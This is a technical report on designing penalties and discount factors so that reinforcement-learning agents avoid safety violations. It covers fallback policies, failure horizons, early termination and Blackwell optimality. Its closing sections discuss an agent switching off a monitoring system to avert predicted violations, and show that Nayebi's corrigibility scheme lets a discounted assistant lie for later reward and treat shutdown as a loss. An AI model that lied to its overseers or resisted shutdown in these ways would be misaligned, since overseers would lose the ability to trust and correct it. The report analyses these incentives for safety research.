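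Suppose the fallback reaches a resting state within m steps and then earns at least b a step, with b no lower than r_min. In the worst case, the first m steps pay r_min each. The return is then at least

F = [r_min (1 − γ^m) + b γ^m]/(1 − γ)

and so f = r_min + γ^m (b − r_min). At a true resting state, the same action leaves the robot where it is, so b is simply the reward for that action in that state. If there are several resting states, b is the lowest such reward.

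The table shows the effect for rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9, H = 10 and a fallback that earns b from the start (m = 0). The published column uses the exponent H, as Thomas and colleagues do, and the strict columns use H + 1.

| b | C (published) | C (strict) | K (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 21.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.55 | 15.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
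| 0.8 | −0.43 | −0.36 | none needed |

At b = 0.8 the threshold is below zero, so the agent stays safe without a penalty. It would stay safe even if the forbidden state gave a reward of up to 0.36 per step. The strict threshold reaches zero at b = 0.69.

A fallback is worth less when the agent takes longer to reach the resting state, so the required K is larger. With b = 0.8, the required K is 1.2 if the agent needs two steps, 6.8 if it needs five and 13.0 if it needs ten.

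The braking car shows that a few steps can matter. At γ = 0.99, its best unsafe path was worth 4.90, slightly less than the 5 it would get by earning 0.05 a step forever. Now suppose the car is certain to earn 0.05 a step only once it is stationary, and may earn nothing during the four steps of braking. The floor falls to 4.80, and the designer needs a penalty of about 0.1. If a stationary car earns nothing, as when the reward is for speed, the fallback of stopping gives no higher floor than the crudest estimate.

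Full braking works from every state in the car's kernel, because nothing can prevent a collision that braking cannot. Other fallbacks may fail from some states where a better policy could stay safe, and then the floor does not cover the whole kernel. The designer can then treat any state from which the fallback fails as a violation. Starting from any remaining state, the fallback never enters such a state, so the remaining states form a new kernel, and H drops to zero because every state outside it already counts as a violation. With γ = 0.9 and f = 0, K = 1.12 is then enough. However, the agent can no longer use the states where only a better policy could stay safe. Allowing the fallback more steps to reach its resting state can make some of them usable again, but the larger m lowers the floor.

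### Fallbacks proven safe for a limited time

The floor includes b at every step forever, so the fallback has to stay safe forever. For example, suppose a drone earns 0.8 a step while it hovers over a site, with γ = 0.9. A full charge lasts 20 steps, and the landing pad is 11 steps away. The drone earns nothing while flying to the pad or sitting on it. With only ten steps of charge left, it cannot reach the pad, so H is 10.

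If the designer treats hovering as a resting state with b = 0.8, the floor is 8. No unsafe path with rewards of at most 1 can be worth more than 6.86, so the designer concludes that the task needs no penalty. In reality, a drone that hovers until it falls has a return of 7.03, while one that leaves after nine steps and lands has a return of 4.90, so an optimal agent lets it fall. A penalty above 17.5 would make it land, so the 21.9 given by the crudest floor would have been enough. A test that started with a full charge and stopped after 15 steps would not have revealed the problem with hovering.

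Passing a test shorter than H does not even show that the agent is in the kernel. The car 48 metres from the pedestrian can no longer avoid a crash, yet it passes a three-second braking test and crashes in the next second.

If the fallback passed a test of H + 1 steps from every state in the kernel, this would prove that it keeps the agent safe indefinitely. After one step, the agent could still last another H steps, which is impossible from an irrecoverable state. It would therefore still be in the kernel, and the same argument would apply to the next step. The drone would also have to be tested with 11 steps of charge left, when hovering fails. But checking every state is seldom possible for a robot with many joints, and testing only the states that an agent happens to visit does not give the same proof, because the fallback may lead to an untested state.

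The usual solution is to split the proof in two. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, require a fallback to reach a certain set of states within a time limit, without a violation on the way, and then stay there. A finite simulation can check the first part. The second part needs an argument about the set, and that argument is trivial for a parked car but harder for most other machines. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes that the designer already has such a set and a policy that stays inside it.

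Bastani gives the argument for machines whose resting state is unstable. A pole balanced upright on a cart is at rest, but the slightest disturbance topples it. He therefore adds a controller that corrects small errors, and calculates a region around the balance point where the controller provably keeps the pole up. The pole may move within that region, so b must be the lowest reward the controller can earn there, which may be less than the reward at the balance point.

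## Choosing the discount factor for a given failure horizon

The calculations so far took γ as given, but a designer can usually choose it. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) observe that practitioners tend to treat γ as a fixed part of the task or a setting to tune, and seldom consider how it changes the policy the agent learns. The choice matters a great deal for safety because the penalty for a violation is discounted by a factor of γ for each step before it occurs.

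### Discounting over the failure horizon

Each step of delay multiplies a penalty's present value by γ, so the designer has to divide the penalty by γ to compensate. Over a failure horizon of H steps, the penalty must therefore grow by a factor of γ^(−H), or γ^(−(H+1)) if the step out of the viability kernel is included. In continuous time, Massiani and colleagues weight a reward at time t by e^(−t/τ), so if a failure can take as long as T_f, the factor is e^(T_f/τ). This is 2.7 when T_f equals τ, 148 when T_f is 5τ and about 22,000 when T_f is 10τ.

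The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), plays nearly the same role in discrete time. For γ close to 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1 − γ, so for a failure horizon H, the factor γ^(−H) is roughly e^(H(1 − γ)). A failure horizon equal to the effective horizon therefore gives a factor of about e (2.87 at γ = 0.9 and 2.73 at γ = 0.99), and a shorter one gives a smaller factor.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and an unsafe path can collect 100 of them before the violation. The strict formula then requires the one-off penalty K to exceed about 376,000 at γ = 0.9, 3,360 at γ = 0.95, 327 at γ = 0.98 and 173 at γ = 0.99. The required penalty never falls below 100, because it must cancel 100 rewards. Most of the reduction therefore comes from making the effective horizon about as long as the failure horizon, and raising γ further lowers the required penalty only a little.

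### Discount factors that need no penalty

If safe behaviour pays well enough, a high γ can do the whole job. Suppose that an unsafe path collects H rewards and nothing after the violation, and that the agent can always earn at least b a step by staying safe. By the same comparison of returns as before, the safe path is certain to win if

r_max(1 − γ^H) < b

Divide by r_max and rearrange to get γ^H > 1 − b/r_max, and then take the H-th root:

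γ > (1 − b/r_max)^(1/H)

For b/r_max = 0.5 and H = 10, γ must exceed 0.933. Here H is the total number of rewards on the unsafe path. If we count H from the irrecoverable state instead, the exponent on b/r_max is 1/(H + 1) and the threshold rises to 0.939, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 16 steps.

The requirement tightens quickly as safe behaviour becomes less rewarding. When the safe reward b is small, the effective horizon has to be roughly (H + 1) × r_max/b steps. With H = 10, it has to be 105 steps if staying safe earns a tenth of the maximum reward, and nearly 1,100 if it earns a hundredth. The braking car that earned 0.05 a step by driving carefully needed γ above 0.9898, so 0.99 was only just enough.

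The threshold is also higher when the fallback policy takes time to start earning rewards. With H = 10, the fallback that earns nothing for ten steps and 0.8 a step afterwards needed a penalty of 13.0 at γ = 0.9. Above about γ = 0.946 it needs none, because the long safe future then outweighs the ten lost rewards. If b is zero, the threshold is 1, so no discount factor can replace the penalty.

### Negative rewards and the robot on the shelf

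The robot on a shelf, described earlier, shows that raising γ can also make things worse. Massiani and colleagues solved this example exactly. Driving costs the robot 1 per unit of time, and falling earns it 1. For a shelf of length L, a driving speed v and a fall that lasts T_f, the penalty p for hitting the ground must exceed

τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ))) e^(T_f/τ) − τ

This expression is easier to read in parts. A robot at the ledge that chooses to fall avoids the cost of driving to the far end, which is τ(1 − e^(−L/(vτ))), and collects a falling reward of τ(1 − e^(−T_f/τ)). The penalty has to cancel the sum of the two, multiplied by e^(T_f/τ) because it arrives after the fall. With L = 1, v = 0.2 and T_f = 1, the drive takes five units of time and the fall takes one:

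| τ | Driving cost avoided | Falling reward | Multiplier | Penalty threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.199 | 148.4 | 59.2 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.632 | 2.718 | 4.42 |
| 2 | 1.836 | 0.787 | 1.649 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 3.935 | 0.952 | 1.105 | 5.40 |
| 100 | 4.877 | 0.995 | 1.010 | 5.93 |

At τ = 0.2, the robot discounts the future so steeply that reaching the ground carries little weight, and the multiplier accounts for nearly all of the threshold. Increasing τ shrinks the multiplier but gives more weight to the reward lost while driving. The threshold falls to a minimum of about 4.24 near τ = 1.45, then rises towards 6, the undiscounted sum of the five units of reward lost while driving and the one unit gained by falling.

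A penalty of 5.5 is therefore enough at τ = 10 but not at τ = 0.2 or τ = 100. The threshold rises at large τ only because the reward for driving on the shelf is negative. If that reward were zero, the threshold would be 29.5 at τ = 0.2, 1.72 at τ = 1 and 1.05 at τ = 10, and it would keep falling towards 1 as τ increased.

In the shelf example, the negative rewards stop when the robot reaches the far end. If they never stop, the one-off penalty needed to deter a crash grows without limit as γ rises. For the earlier agent that loses 0.1 at every safe step, a penalty of 20 deters an immediate crash at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, staying safe is worth −100, so the agent crashes to escape the losses. A designer who raises γ to make an agent more careful should first check the sign of the rewards for safe behaviour. A per-step penalty C is more robust here because any value above 0.1 rules out the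 immediate crash at both discount factors.

### Time steps and early warnings

γ is a discount per step, so its meaning changes with the length of a step. To keep the discount per second the same, the designer raises the old γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one.

Suppose a controller runs at one-second steps with rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9 and a failure horizon of 10 seconds. These values require K to exceed 21.9. If the step is shortened to 0.1 seconds and the rewards are scaled to run from 0 to 0.1, the failure horizon H becomes 100 steps. K then has to exceed about 41,800 if γ stays at 0.9, but only 18.1 if γ is rescaled to 0.9^0.1, or 0.9895. (The small drop from 21.9 comes mainly from the step out of the kernel, which now lasts a tenth of a second.) The per-step penalty C also needs rescaling because it applies ten times as often, and its threshold falls from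 2.19 to 0.19.

If the designer cannot raise γ, for instance because training becomes unstable, they can instead reduce H/τ by shortening the delay, as adding irrecoverable states to the forbidden list did earlier. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier of two states on the same path to an unavoidable failure. If the shelf robot is penalised when it leaves the ledge, the multiplier disappears, and the threshold at τ = 0.2 drops from 59.2 to 0.40 even if the robot still collects the falling reward. A sensor that detects when the wheels leave the shelf would be enough, as long as it does not also react to a recoverable wobble.

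### Failures that can be delayed without limit

All of this assumes that some H or T_f exists, but many standard models of motion have neither. One example is a pole that nobody can push back upright, whose lean doubles every second, and which counts as fallen at 30 degrees. It takes 4.9 seconds to fall from a lean of 1 degree, 11.6 seconds from 0.01 degrees and 18.2 seconds from 0.0001 degrees. Each halving of the starting lean adds another second, so there is no longest time to failure.

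The pole's motion is Lipschitz, which means that the velocities at two nearby states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. A state just outside the viability kernel therefore moves almost exactly like one on its edge for a long time, and the closer it starts, the longer this lasts. Massiani and colleagues note that their continuous-time results require dynamics that are not Lipschitz. Their condition needs a gap between the values inside the kernel and those outside, and under Lipschitz dynamics the gap closes at the edge. The shelf has a gap because the robot's speed jumps when it crosses the ledge. Smooth models would need a different kind of condition, which Massiani and colleagues leave open. An agent may still be safe when the present condition fails, but this argument cannot guarantee it.

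An unlimited delay before failure is arguably often a defect of the model. A common model of two-legged walking contains states from which a robot is bound to fall, but only after infinitely many steps. Numerical studies of similar models, however, find that a walker that can avoid falling at all can stop within two steps. Similarly, honeybees slow down on landing in a way that should in theory take forever, but they land because their outstretched legs touch the surface first. In such cases, the designer can take T_f from measurements or switch to a model that changes abruptly near failure.

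Dividing the states into a grid also makes H finite, but possibly too large to be useful. A deterministic path through irrecoverable states cannot revisit a state, because the agent could then repeat the loop forever without failing. H is therefore at most the number of irrecoverable states. The satellite model of Massiani and colleagues has a 401 by 301 grid, so this bound alone allows failure to be delayed by up to 120,701 steps. At γ = 0.6, the corresponding penalty would be absurdly large.

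No single γ works either when the delay is unlimited, as with a machine that slowly loses coolant. Suppose the alternative to running the machine gives half as much reward per step and is safe forever. If the machine has enough coolant for n steps, γ must exceed 0.5^(1/n), which approaches 1 as n grows. A better remedy is the fallback-policy approach already described, which reduces H to zero. Here the fallback could be an orderly shutdown, and losing the ability to shut down would count as a violation, whatever the coolant level.

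### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

A higher γ shrinks the exponential factor, so one might remove discounting altogether and use average reward instead. A policy's average reward is its total reward over the first T steps divided by T, in the limit as T grows. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that this measure is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite time.

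Under long-run average reward, the failure horizon no longer matters. A safe path that earns 0.5 per step averages 0.5, while a path that earns 1 per step for a million steps and then nothing averages 0. With a per-step penalty of C, every path that ends in an absorbing violation averages −C, so C only needs to exceed −r_min. The strict formula gives the same condition as γ approaches 1.

A one-off penalty, however large, doesn't change the average reward over infinitely many steps. On the shelf, the average is 0 whether the robot reaches the far end or breaks, so an agent that maximizes only average reward has no reason to prefer either outcome.

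Blackwell optimality settles such ties by requiring a policy to maximise the discounted return for every γ sufficiently close to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. In outline, the value of a fixed policy solves linear equations whose coefficients contain γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors. There are finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so their ranking stays the same above some discount factor less than 1.

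A Blackwell optimal policy also has the best average reward, but the converse is not always true. The same argument divides the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy, a result restated in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026).

Raising the discount factor can make an agent switch from safe to unsafe behavior and back again. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives an immediate reward of 1 and nothing more. Another gives nothing at first, then 6, then −8, for a return of 6γ − 8γ². If we read the −8 as a penalty for a violation, the second action is the unsafe one. Its return is 0.88 at γ = 0.2, 1.12 at γ = 0.4 and 0.72 at γ = 0.6, so the agent chooses it only at 0.4. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times as γ rises, so we can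 infer little about one discount factor from a test at another.

### How close to 1 is close enough

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted return is also Blackwell optimal. This is stricter than requiring one particular Blackwell optimal policy to remain optimal at every higher discount factor. Their example has a third action, whose return equals 1 at γ = 0.75 and is lower at every other γ. The action that gives an immediate reward of 1 is optimal from γ = 0.5 upwards, but at 0.75 an algorithm could select the tied action instead, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75.

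They also gave the first upper bound on it that assumes nothing about how the states connect, only that the rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. For ten states, probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the bound requires an effective horizon with more than 550 digits.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, reduced this greatly. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to polynomials with lower degrees and smaller coefficients. With n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, the quantity γ/(1 − γ) never has to exceed

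4W M^(n−1) × B

where B is the largest number of ways to choose a fixed-size group from n + 1 items. For the ten-state task this comes to about 1.8 trillion.

Some tasks do need a horizon of nearly that order. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one. Restated for an agent that maximises reward, it offers a choice between waiting, which gives no reward, and a gamble, which gives a reward of 1 each time. The gamble leads into a chain of states, and at each link the agent has a one-in-M chance of moving on and otherwise returns to the start. The end of the chain is absorbing and gives a reward of −1 at every step. With ten states and M = 10, a gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the end, so an agent declines it only if its effective horizon is about a billion steps or more.

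Deterministic tasks are easier. For average reward, Allamigeon and colleagues recover a 1996 bound under which the effective horizon needs to grow no faster than W n³. With 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, about 667,000 steps are always enough. They also prove that Blackwell optimality can be harder to reach, because in some deterministic tasks the required horizon grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known upper bound grows faster still, so the exact worst-case growth rate remains unknown.

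These bounds must cover every task of a given size, including those in which the average rewards of two policies differ only slightly. A designer who knows the failure horizon, H, can use a much lower γ. If a deterministic task has the same rewards, safe behaviour always earns at least 0, a violation leads to a reward of −1 per step for ever, and H is 10, then any γ above 0.939 keeps the optimal agent safe, whether the task has 100 states or a million. This guarantee covers only safety, while the general bounds also ensure that the agent picks the safe policy that is best in the long run.

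Setting γ much higher than necessary can make training harder and cause rounding errors. Moghimi and colleagues cite earlier work in which γ near 1 sharply increased the variance of the learning updates, making training unstable and slow. Allamigeon and colleagues report that the bounds in the theoretical guarantees for some methods that learn from samples grow with the cube of the effective horizon, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies them by about 1,000. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends a γ at or above the Blackwell threshold but not too close to 1, because at finite precision a very high γ can leave only the coarser criteria, such as average reward, distinguishable. For example, with an effective horizon of 100 million steps and rewards near 1, returns are near 100 million. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers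 of that size are 8 apart, so a penalty of 3 can be lost to rounding.

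## Treating violations that do not end the task

The penalties derived so far are for absorbing violations, which end all task reward. After many violations, however, the task continues. A robot falls and gets up again, a car crosses a solid line and drives on, or a furnace exceeds its temperature limit for a minute and then cools down. Because the agent can keep earning reward in these cases, a penalty that is large enough for an absorbing violation may be far too small.

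### The reward still to come

Take the worst case again. The agent earns r_max at every step for ever, and the designer charges K once, when the violation occurs at step H. The safe path earns only r_min at every step. It is certain to win if

r_max/(1 − γ) − γ^H K < r_min/(1 − γ)

which rearranges to

K > (r_max − r_min)/((1 − γ)γ^H)

For rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, K must exceed 110.6, whereas the formula for absorbing violations gave 10.6. The difference is r_max/(1 − γ), or 100, which is the most discounted reward an agent can still collect after the violation. An absorbing violation already removes this reward, so the penalty can be smaller by that amount. Counting the step out of the viability kernel raises both figures by 1.1, to 111.7 and 11.7. The bound also covers paths with several violations, since each one after the first only adds another penalty.

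The worst case is realistic when a violation gives the agent access to higher rewards. Suppose a warehouse robot is stuck behind a closed gate and earns nothing. If it rams the gate, which the designer has forbidden, it can earn 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, those rewards have a discounted value of about 100, so a penalty of 11.7 would not stop it.

The gain from a violation is often temporary, and a much smaller penalty is then enough to deter it. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 a step by walking. If it runs, it earns 1 a step for 11 steps, then falls and gets straight up where it started. Each run gains 5.23 over walking after discounting, so any penalty K above about 5.84 deters it. If the fall were final, no penalty would be needed, because walking forever earns far more than 11 steps of running. If K is slightly too small, say 5.5, the robot will run and fall repeatedly, because each run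 still gains more than the discounted penalty takes away, whereas the same mistake with an absorbing violation would lead to only one fall.

The conversion between the per-step penalty C and the one-off penalty K also fails here, because it holds only if the agent receives C for ever. At γ = 0.99, matching a K of 111.7 takes a C of 22.8 if the agent spends five steps in the forbidden state, and the full 111.7 if it spends only one. The absorbing formula would have set C at 0.117. Applying K only on entry, however, lets the agent stay in the forbidden region with no further penalty. A designer who wants the agent to leave quickly should apply a penalty at every step there, and make it large enough to deter the shortest visit.

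### Ending the episode at a violation

Many training programs end the episode at a violation even if the real machine could carry on. *Recovery RL* (2020), which trains a separate policy to steer the agent away from danger, assumes that episodes end this way and notes that this is equivalent to moving the agent to an absorbing state with zero reward. Whether ending the episode deters the agent depends on whether the rewards it would have received afterward are positive or negative.

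The table gives the K required in each case at γ = 0.99 and H = 10, with the step out of the kernel included.

| Task rewards | K if the episode ends | K if the task continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 11.7 | 111.7 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 61.7 | 111.7 |
| −1 to 0 | 111.7 | 111.7 |
| −2 to −1 | 211.7 | 111.7 |

When the task continues, only the difference between r_max and r_min matters, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. The two columns agree when r_max is 0, because the highest possible return after a violation is then 0 in either case. When r_max is negative, ending the episode gives the agent an incentive to commit the violation.

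Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this. They studied idealised agents that maximise expected reward in any environment a computer could simulate, and defined death as the point at which the environment stops sending the agent anything. They showed that such an agent behaves as if death were an absorbing state with zero reward, even though no one specified that reward. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain, immediate death if all rewards are non-negative, and seeks it if all rewards are negative. Shifting the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 is enough to reverse its behaviour. The avoidance result covers only immediate death, so it does not rule out a path that earns high rewards and ends in death later, such as the 69-step path at γ = 0.99 in the first example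 of this report.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turned early termination into a method of its own. Their tasks have a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Once the agent has used up its allowance of violations, it receives a reward r_e at every remaining step. They prove that the optimal policy is then the same as under the original safety constraint, as long as r_e is small enough. They do not say how small, but for a task that allows no violations it is easy to work out. The hardest case is an agent that earns r_max until the last of N steps and violates only then, so that it receives r_e just once. To deter it, r_e must be below

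r_min − (N − 1)(r_max − r_min)

For 1,000 steps and rewards from 0 to 1, that is −999. Simply stopping the episode, with r_e = 0, gives no such guarantee.

Early termination can also speed up learning. In deterministic tasks with finitely many states, the worst-case loss while learning grows with the number of states, and termination merges all the forbidden states into one. For a task with 1,000 states of which 600 are forbidden, this reduces the worst-case loss by a factor of about 2.5, according to Sun and colleagues' formula. But the agent also sees less of its surroundings. In a maze with lava, an agent that moves at random keeps hitting the lava and starting again, so it rarely gets far from the start. Sun and colleagues addressed this by adding a network that summarises the agent's recent experience, to help it carry over what it learns from one part of the maze to another.

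Even when a machine can survive a violation, ending training episodes there has an advantage, because with positive rewards K can be 11.7 instead of 111.7. An optimal policy trained this way stays in the kernel, and will stay there after deployment as long as nobody trains it further on the full task and nothing pushes it out. If something does, the policy has not been trained on what to do next.

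*CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", objects to strict early termination in training legged robots because a robot learns nothing about getting back within its limits if every violation ends the episode. It proposes partial termination, in which the simulation continues but each violation reduces the weight of all later rewards by a fraction δ between 0 and 1. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses this method and weights the reward at step t by the product of γ(1 − δ) over all steps up to and including t. The fraction δ rises in proportion to the size of the violation, up to a set maximum.

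A single violation therefore reduces everything the agent would otherwise still earn by a fraction δ. At γ = 0.99, with δ = 0.05 and a remaining return of 50, the implied penalty is 2.5. A robot that breaks a limit at every step for a reward of 1 has a return of about 16 instead of 100, so staying within its limits is better if it earns more than about 0.16 a step. The method deters violations only if the agent has positive rewards to lose. If the reward is −1 at every step, constant violation raises the return from −100 to about −16 and becomes the best policy.

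The δ for a given violation also changes during training, because the program measures each violation against the largest recent ones. This keeps the signal from fading as the robot improves. Suppose the maximum δ is 0.25 and a joint exceeds its torque limit by 2 units. If the largest recent excess was 20 units, δ is 0.025, but if it was 4 units, δ is 0.125. This scaling helps learning, but it means that nobody can derive a guarantee from the settings in advance. Even a δ of 1, the highest possible value, only has the same effect as an absorbing violation with no penalty.

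### One violation now or many later

When violations can recur, the agent may have to compare different numbers of them at different times. Suppose the agent can accept a cost of 1 now, or avoid it and pay a cost of 1 at every step from step k onwards. The later costs have a present value of γ^k/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers the immediate violation if

γ^k > 1 − γ

At γ = 0.9, this holds for k up to 21, where the later costs are worth 1.09, but not from k = 22, where they are worth 0.985. The limit rises to 458 steps at γ = 0.99 and 6,904 at γ = 0.999. A more far-sighted agent is therefore more willing to commit a violation today to avoid costs in the distant future.

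The size of the penalty does not affect this. If the penalty per violation is K instead of 1, K multiplies both sides and cancels. Raising the penalty therefore will not stop the agent from committing a preventive violation.

Because later violations are discounted, an agent never commits one violation now to prevent a single one later. At γ = 0.9, it will commit one to prevent two on consecutive steps only if the first of the two is at most six steps away. If the opportunity for prevention stays open, an agent with γ above 0.5 delays its own violation until the last step at which it would still prevent the later ones, which is risky if its forecast of that step is slightly wrong.

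None of this affects an agent in the viability kernel with a sufficient penalty, because it has a path with no violations, and that path is better than every other. The comparison arises when every available path includes a violation, or when the agent wrongly believes so. The second case is more worrying, because an agent with a poor model may commit a violation to prevent a series of violations that would not have happened.

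Sometimes a designer wants the agent to trade a violation now for a better outcome later. Suppose a program controls the outflow from a reservoir and has a daily release limit. If the reservoir is nearly full and a week of heavy rain is coming, exceeding the limit today may avoid exceeding it every day next week. The harms are of the same kind and can be added together, and an engineer can check the forecast. The trade makes less sense if the violation is, for example, switching off a monitoring system. That violation removes the means of checking whether it was justified, and the prediction used to justify it came from the agent itself.

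The effect of a rule against any violation depends on how the designer writes it. One version requires zero violations over the whole path, which Sun and colleagues call a binary task. In the reservoir example, no path satisfies this rule once the rain is certain, so it gives the program no guidance. Another version applies only to the present step and allows any action that is not itself a violation. Under this version, the program stays within the limit today and exceeds it all next week. It puts off every violation it can, but it may commit more in total.

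The step-by-step version needs a permitted action in every state, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) explicitly assumes. Massiani and colleagues point out that it also does not keep the agent out of irrecoverable states, so the designer has to forbid those as well, if they are known.

Safe steps can also cancel out a violation when costs are added up over time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) contrasts two ways of counting. If the limit on a pressure is 5 and the readings are 3, 3 and 9, the differences from the limit are −2, −2 and 4, which add up to zero. Counting only the excess gives 4. The second count is better for a pressure vessel, because low readings do not undo the damage from a high one. But it is still a sum over time, so an agent that minimises it will accept a small excess now to avoid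 a larger total later, unless a rule limits the excess at each step.

The same choice comes up outside robotics. When Anthropic published the document that sets out how it wants its Claude language models to behave, it wrote that firm rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It keeps such rules for especially high-stakes behaviour. One of these "hard constraints" is that Claude should never give significant help with a bioweapons attack. The constraint limits what Claude itself does, and it applies even if helping once seems likely to prevent several attacks.

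### Weight gaps in a proposal for corrigible agents

The arithmetic of recurring violations also matters for a proposal for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, models an assistant and a human who can each switch the assistant off. In each round, the assistant can propose an action and wait for approval, act without approval, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the assistant off.

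The assistant's reward in each round is a weighted sum of five terms, with weights α1 > α2 > α3 > α4 > α5 > 0:

1. deference, which is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down;
2. access to the off switch, which is negative if a move changes the chance that the switch works;
3. truthfulness, which is 1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise;
4. reversibility, which runs from 0 down to −1 and measures how far a move shifts a set of other quantities, compared with doing nothing;
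5. the task reward, which we can scale to lie between −1 and 1.

The weights must be far enough apart that a loss on a higher term outweighs any possible gain on the lower terms. For deference, Nayebi requires α1 > α3 + α4/2 + α5. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy this and the other conditions if the reversibility term is always 0 or −1. In a single round, the best policy is then to wait, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects.

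A gap of this size is not enough over many rounds. If one violation lets the lower-ranked terms gain B at every step from then on, the total discounted gain is B/(1 − γ), and the loss from the violation must be larger than that. At γ = 0.99, the loss must exceed 100 times the one-step gain. Suppose, with the weights above, that a single lie persuades the human to approve a plan that raises the task reward from −1 to 1 in every later round. The lie reduces the reward by 8 for truthfulness and at most 3 for reversibility, but the later rounds gain 2 each, or 198 in total after discounting, so an assistant that maximises the discounted sum will lie.

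Nayebi's theorem for many rounds does not overlook this. It has a further condition, which depends on γ. Let B_max be the sum of the five weights. The reward in a single round always lies between −B_max and B_max. Changing the assistant's move in one round can therefore make each later round worse by at most 2B_max, and the theorem requires each one-round margin to be larger than the discounted total of these losses:

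ε₀ = 2B_max γ/(1 − γ)

The first margin is the least the assistant gains in one round by waiting, and it equals 2α1 − 2α3 − α4 − 2α5. The second, for telling the truth, is 2α3 − α4 − 2α5, and the third, for avoiding irreversible effects, is at most α4 − 2α5. With the example weights, the three margins are 1, 3 and 1. At γ = 0.99, ε₀ is 3,960.

Larger weights do not solve the problem, because they also increase B_max. Nayebi acknowledges this in the proof and concludes that suitable weights exist only for γ below 1/2 or, because of the third margin, below 1/3 at best. But the three conditions together require γ to be smaller still. If the weights are scaled so that α4 = 1, the third margin is below 1, so ε₀ must be too. Since α3 is above 1, the first margin can exceed ε₀ only if 2α1 is more than 3 + ε₀. Adding the other weights makes 2B_max more than 9 + ε₀. So γ/(1 − γ) is less than ε₀/(9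 + ε₀), which is less than 1/10. This means γ must be below 1/11, so the assistant must give the next round less than an eleventh of the weight of the present one.

For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. If this means clipping every round to the same range, from −R to R, it cannot work once γ reaches 1/2, because no margin can exceed 2R and the later rounds can differ by at least 2R in total. The same argument applies to a scheme the paper lists as future work, which would widen the gaps automatically as γ approaches 1.

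The theorem also allows for two kinds of error. The first, ε_model, is the largest gap between the learned reward and the true one in any possible situation. This is a much stronger requirement than the small mean-squared error mentioned in the paper's summary. The second, ε_ctrl, is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best achievable return. The theorem combines them as ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ). The chance of at least one violation in T rounds is then at most this total, multiplied by a factor that depends on the margins and by the sum

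1 + γ^(−1) + γ^(−2) + … + γ^(−(T−1))

The bound includes this sum because a violation in round t reduces the return by only γ^t times the undiscounted loss, so a policy can be very close to optimal and still commit violations in later rounds. For any γ below 1/11, the sum is more than 133 for three rounds and more than 2.5 billion for ten. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary for a general audience, Nayebi says that the failure probability degrades linearly rather than exponentially. That is true of its dependence on the errors, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

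Two other parts of the theorem are also weak. One bounds the chance that a meter, which runs from 0 to 1 as humans lose control, passes 0.9 within ten rounds. That bound is 96% even if the assistant commits no violation. The other guarantees a net benefit to the human, but its condition requires both errors to be zero and the expected task reward to be at its maximum in every round.

In the comments on that summary, a reader doubted that a strict ranking could work in practice. If the agent is at all uncertain about the future, almost any two actions differ slightly in their expected value on the top-ranked term, so the lower terms never affect the choice. The reader concluded that such an agent would have to be short-sighted. Nayebi replied that the four safety terms each test a single step, and the assistant passes by waiting and telling the truth, whatever happens later. Only the task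 reward depends on later steps, and since it ranks last, discounting it does not affect the safety terms.

This would be correct for an assistant that applied the ranking afresh in every round, first discarding every move that fails a safety test and then choosing among the rest. But the theorem describes an assistant that maximises one discounted sum, in which many later rewards can outweigh a loss in the present round. The sum includes later rewards even from the deference term. Nayebi's revised version of 2026 keeps the original definition, under which waiting earns α1 in every round. Read literally, the term is 0 once the assistant is off, because the assistant no longer makes any moves. The assistant therefore loses α1 in every round after a shutdown.

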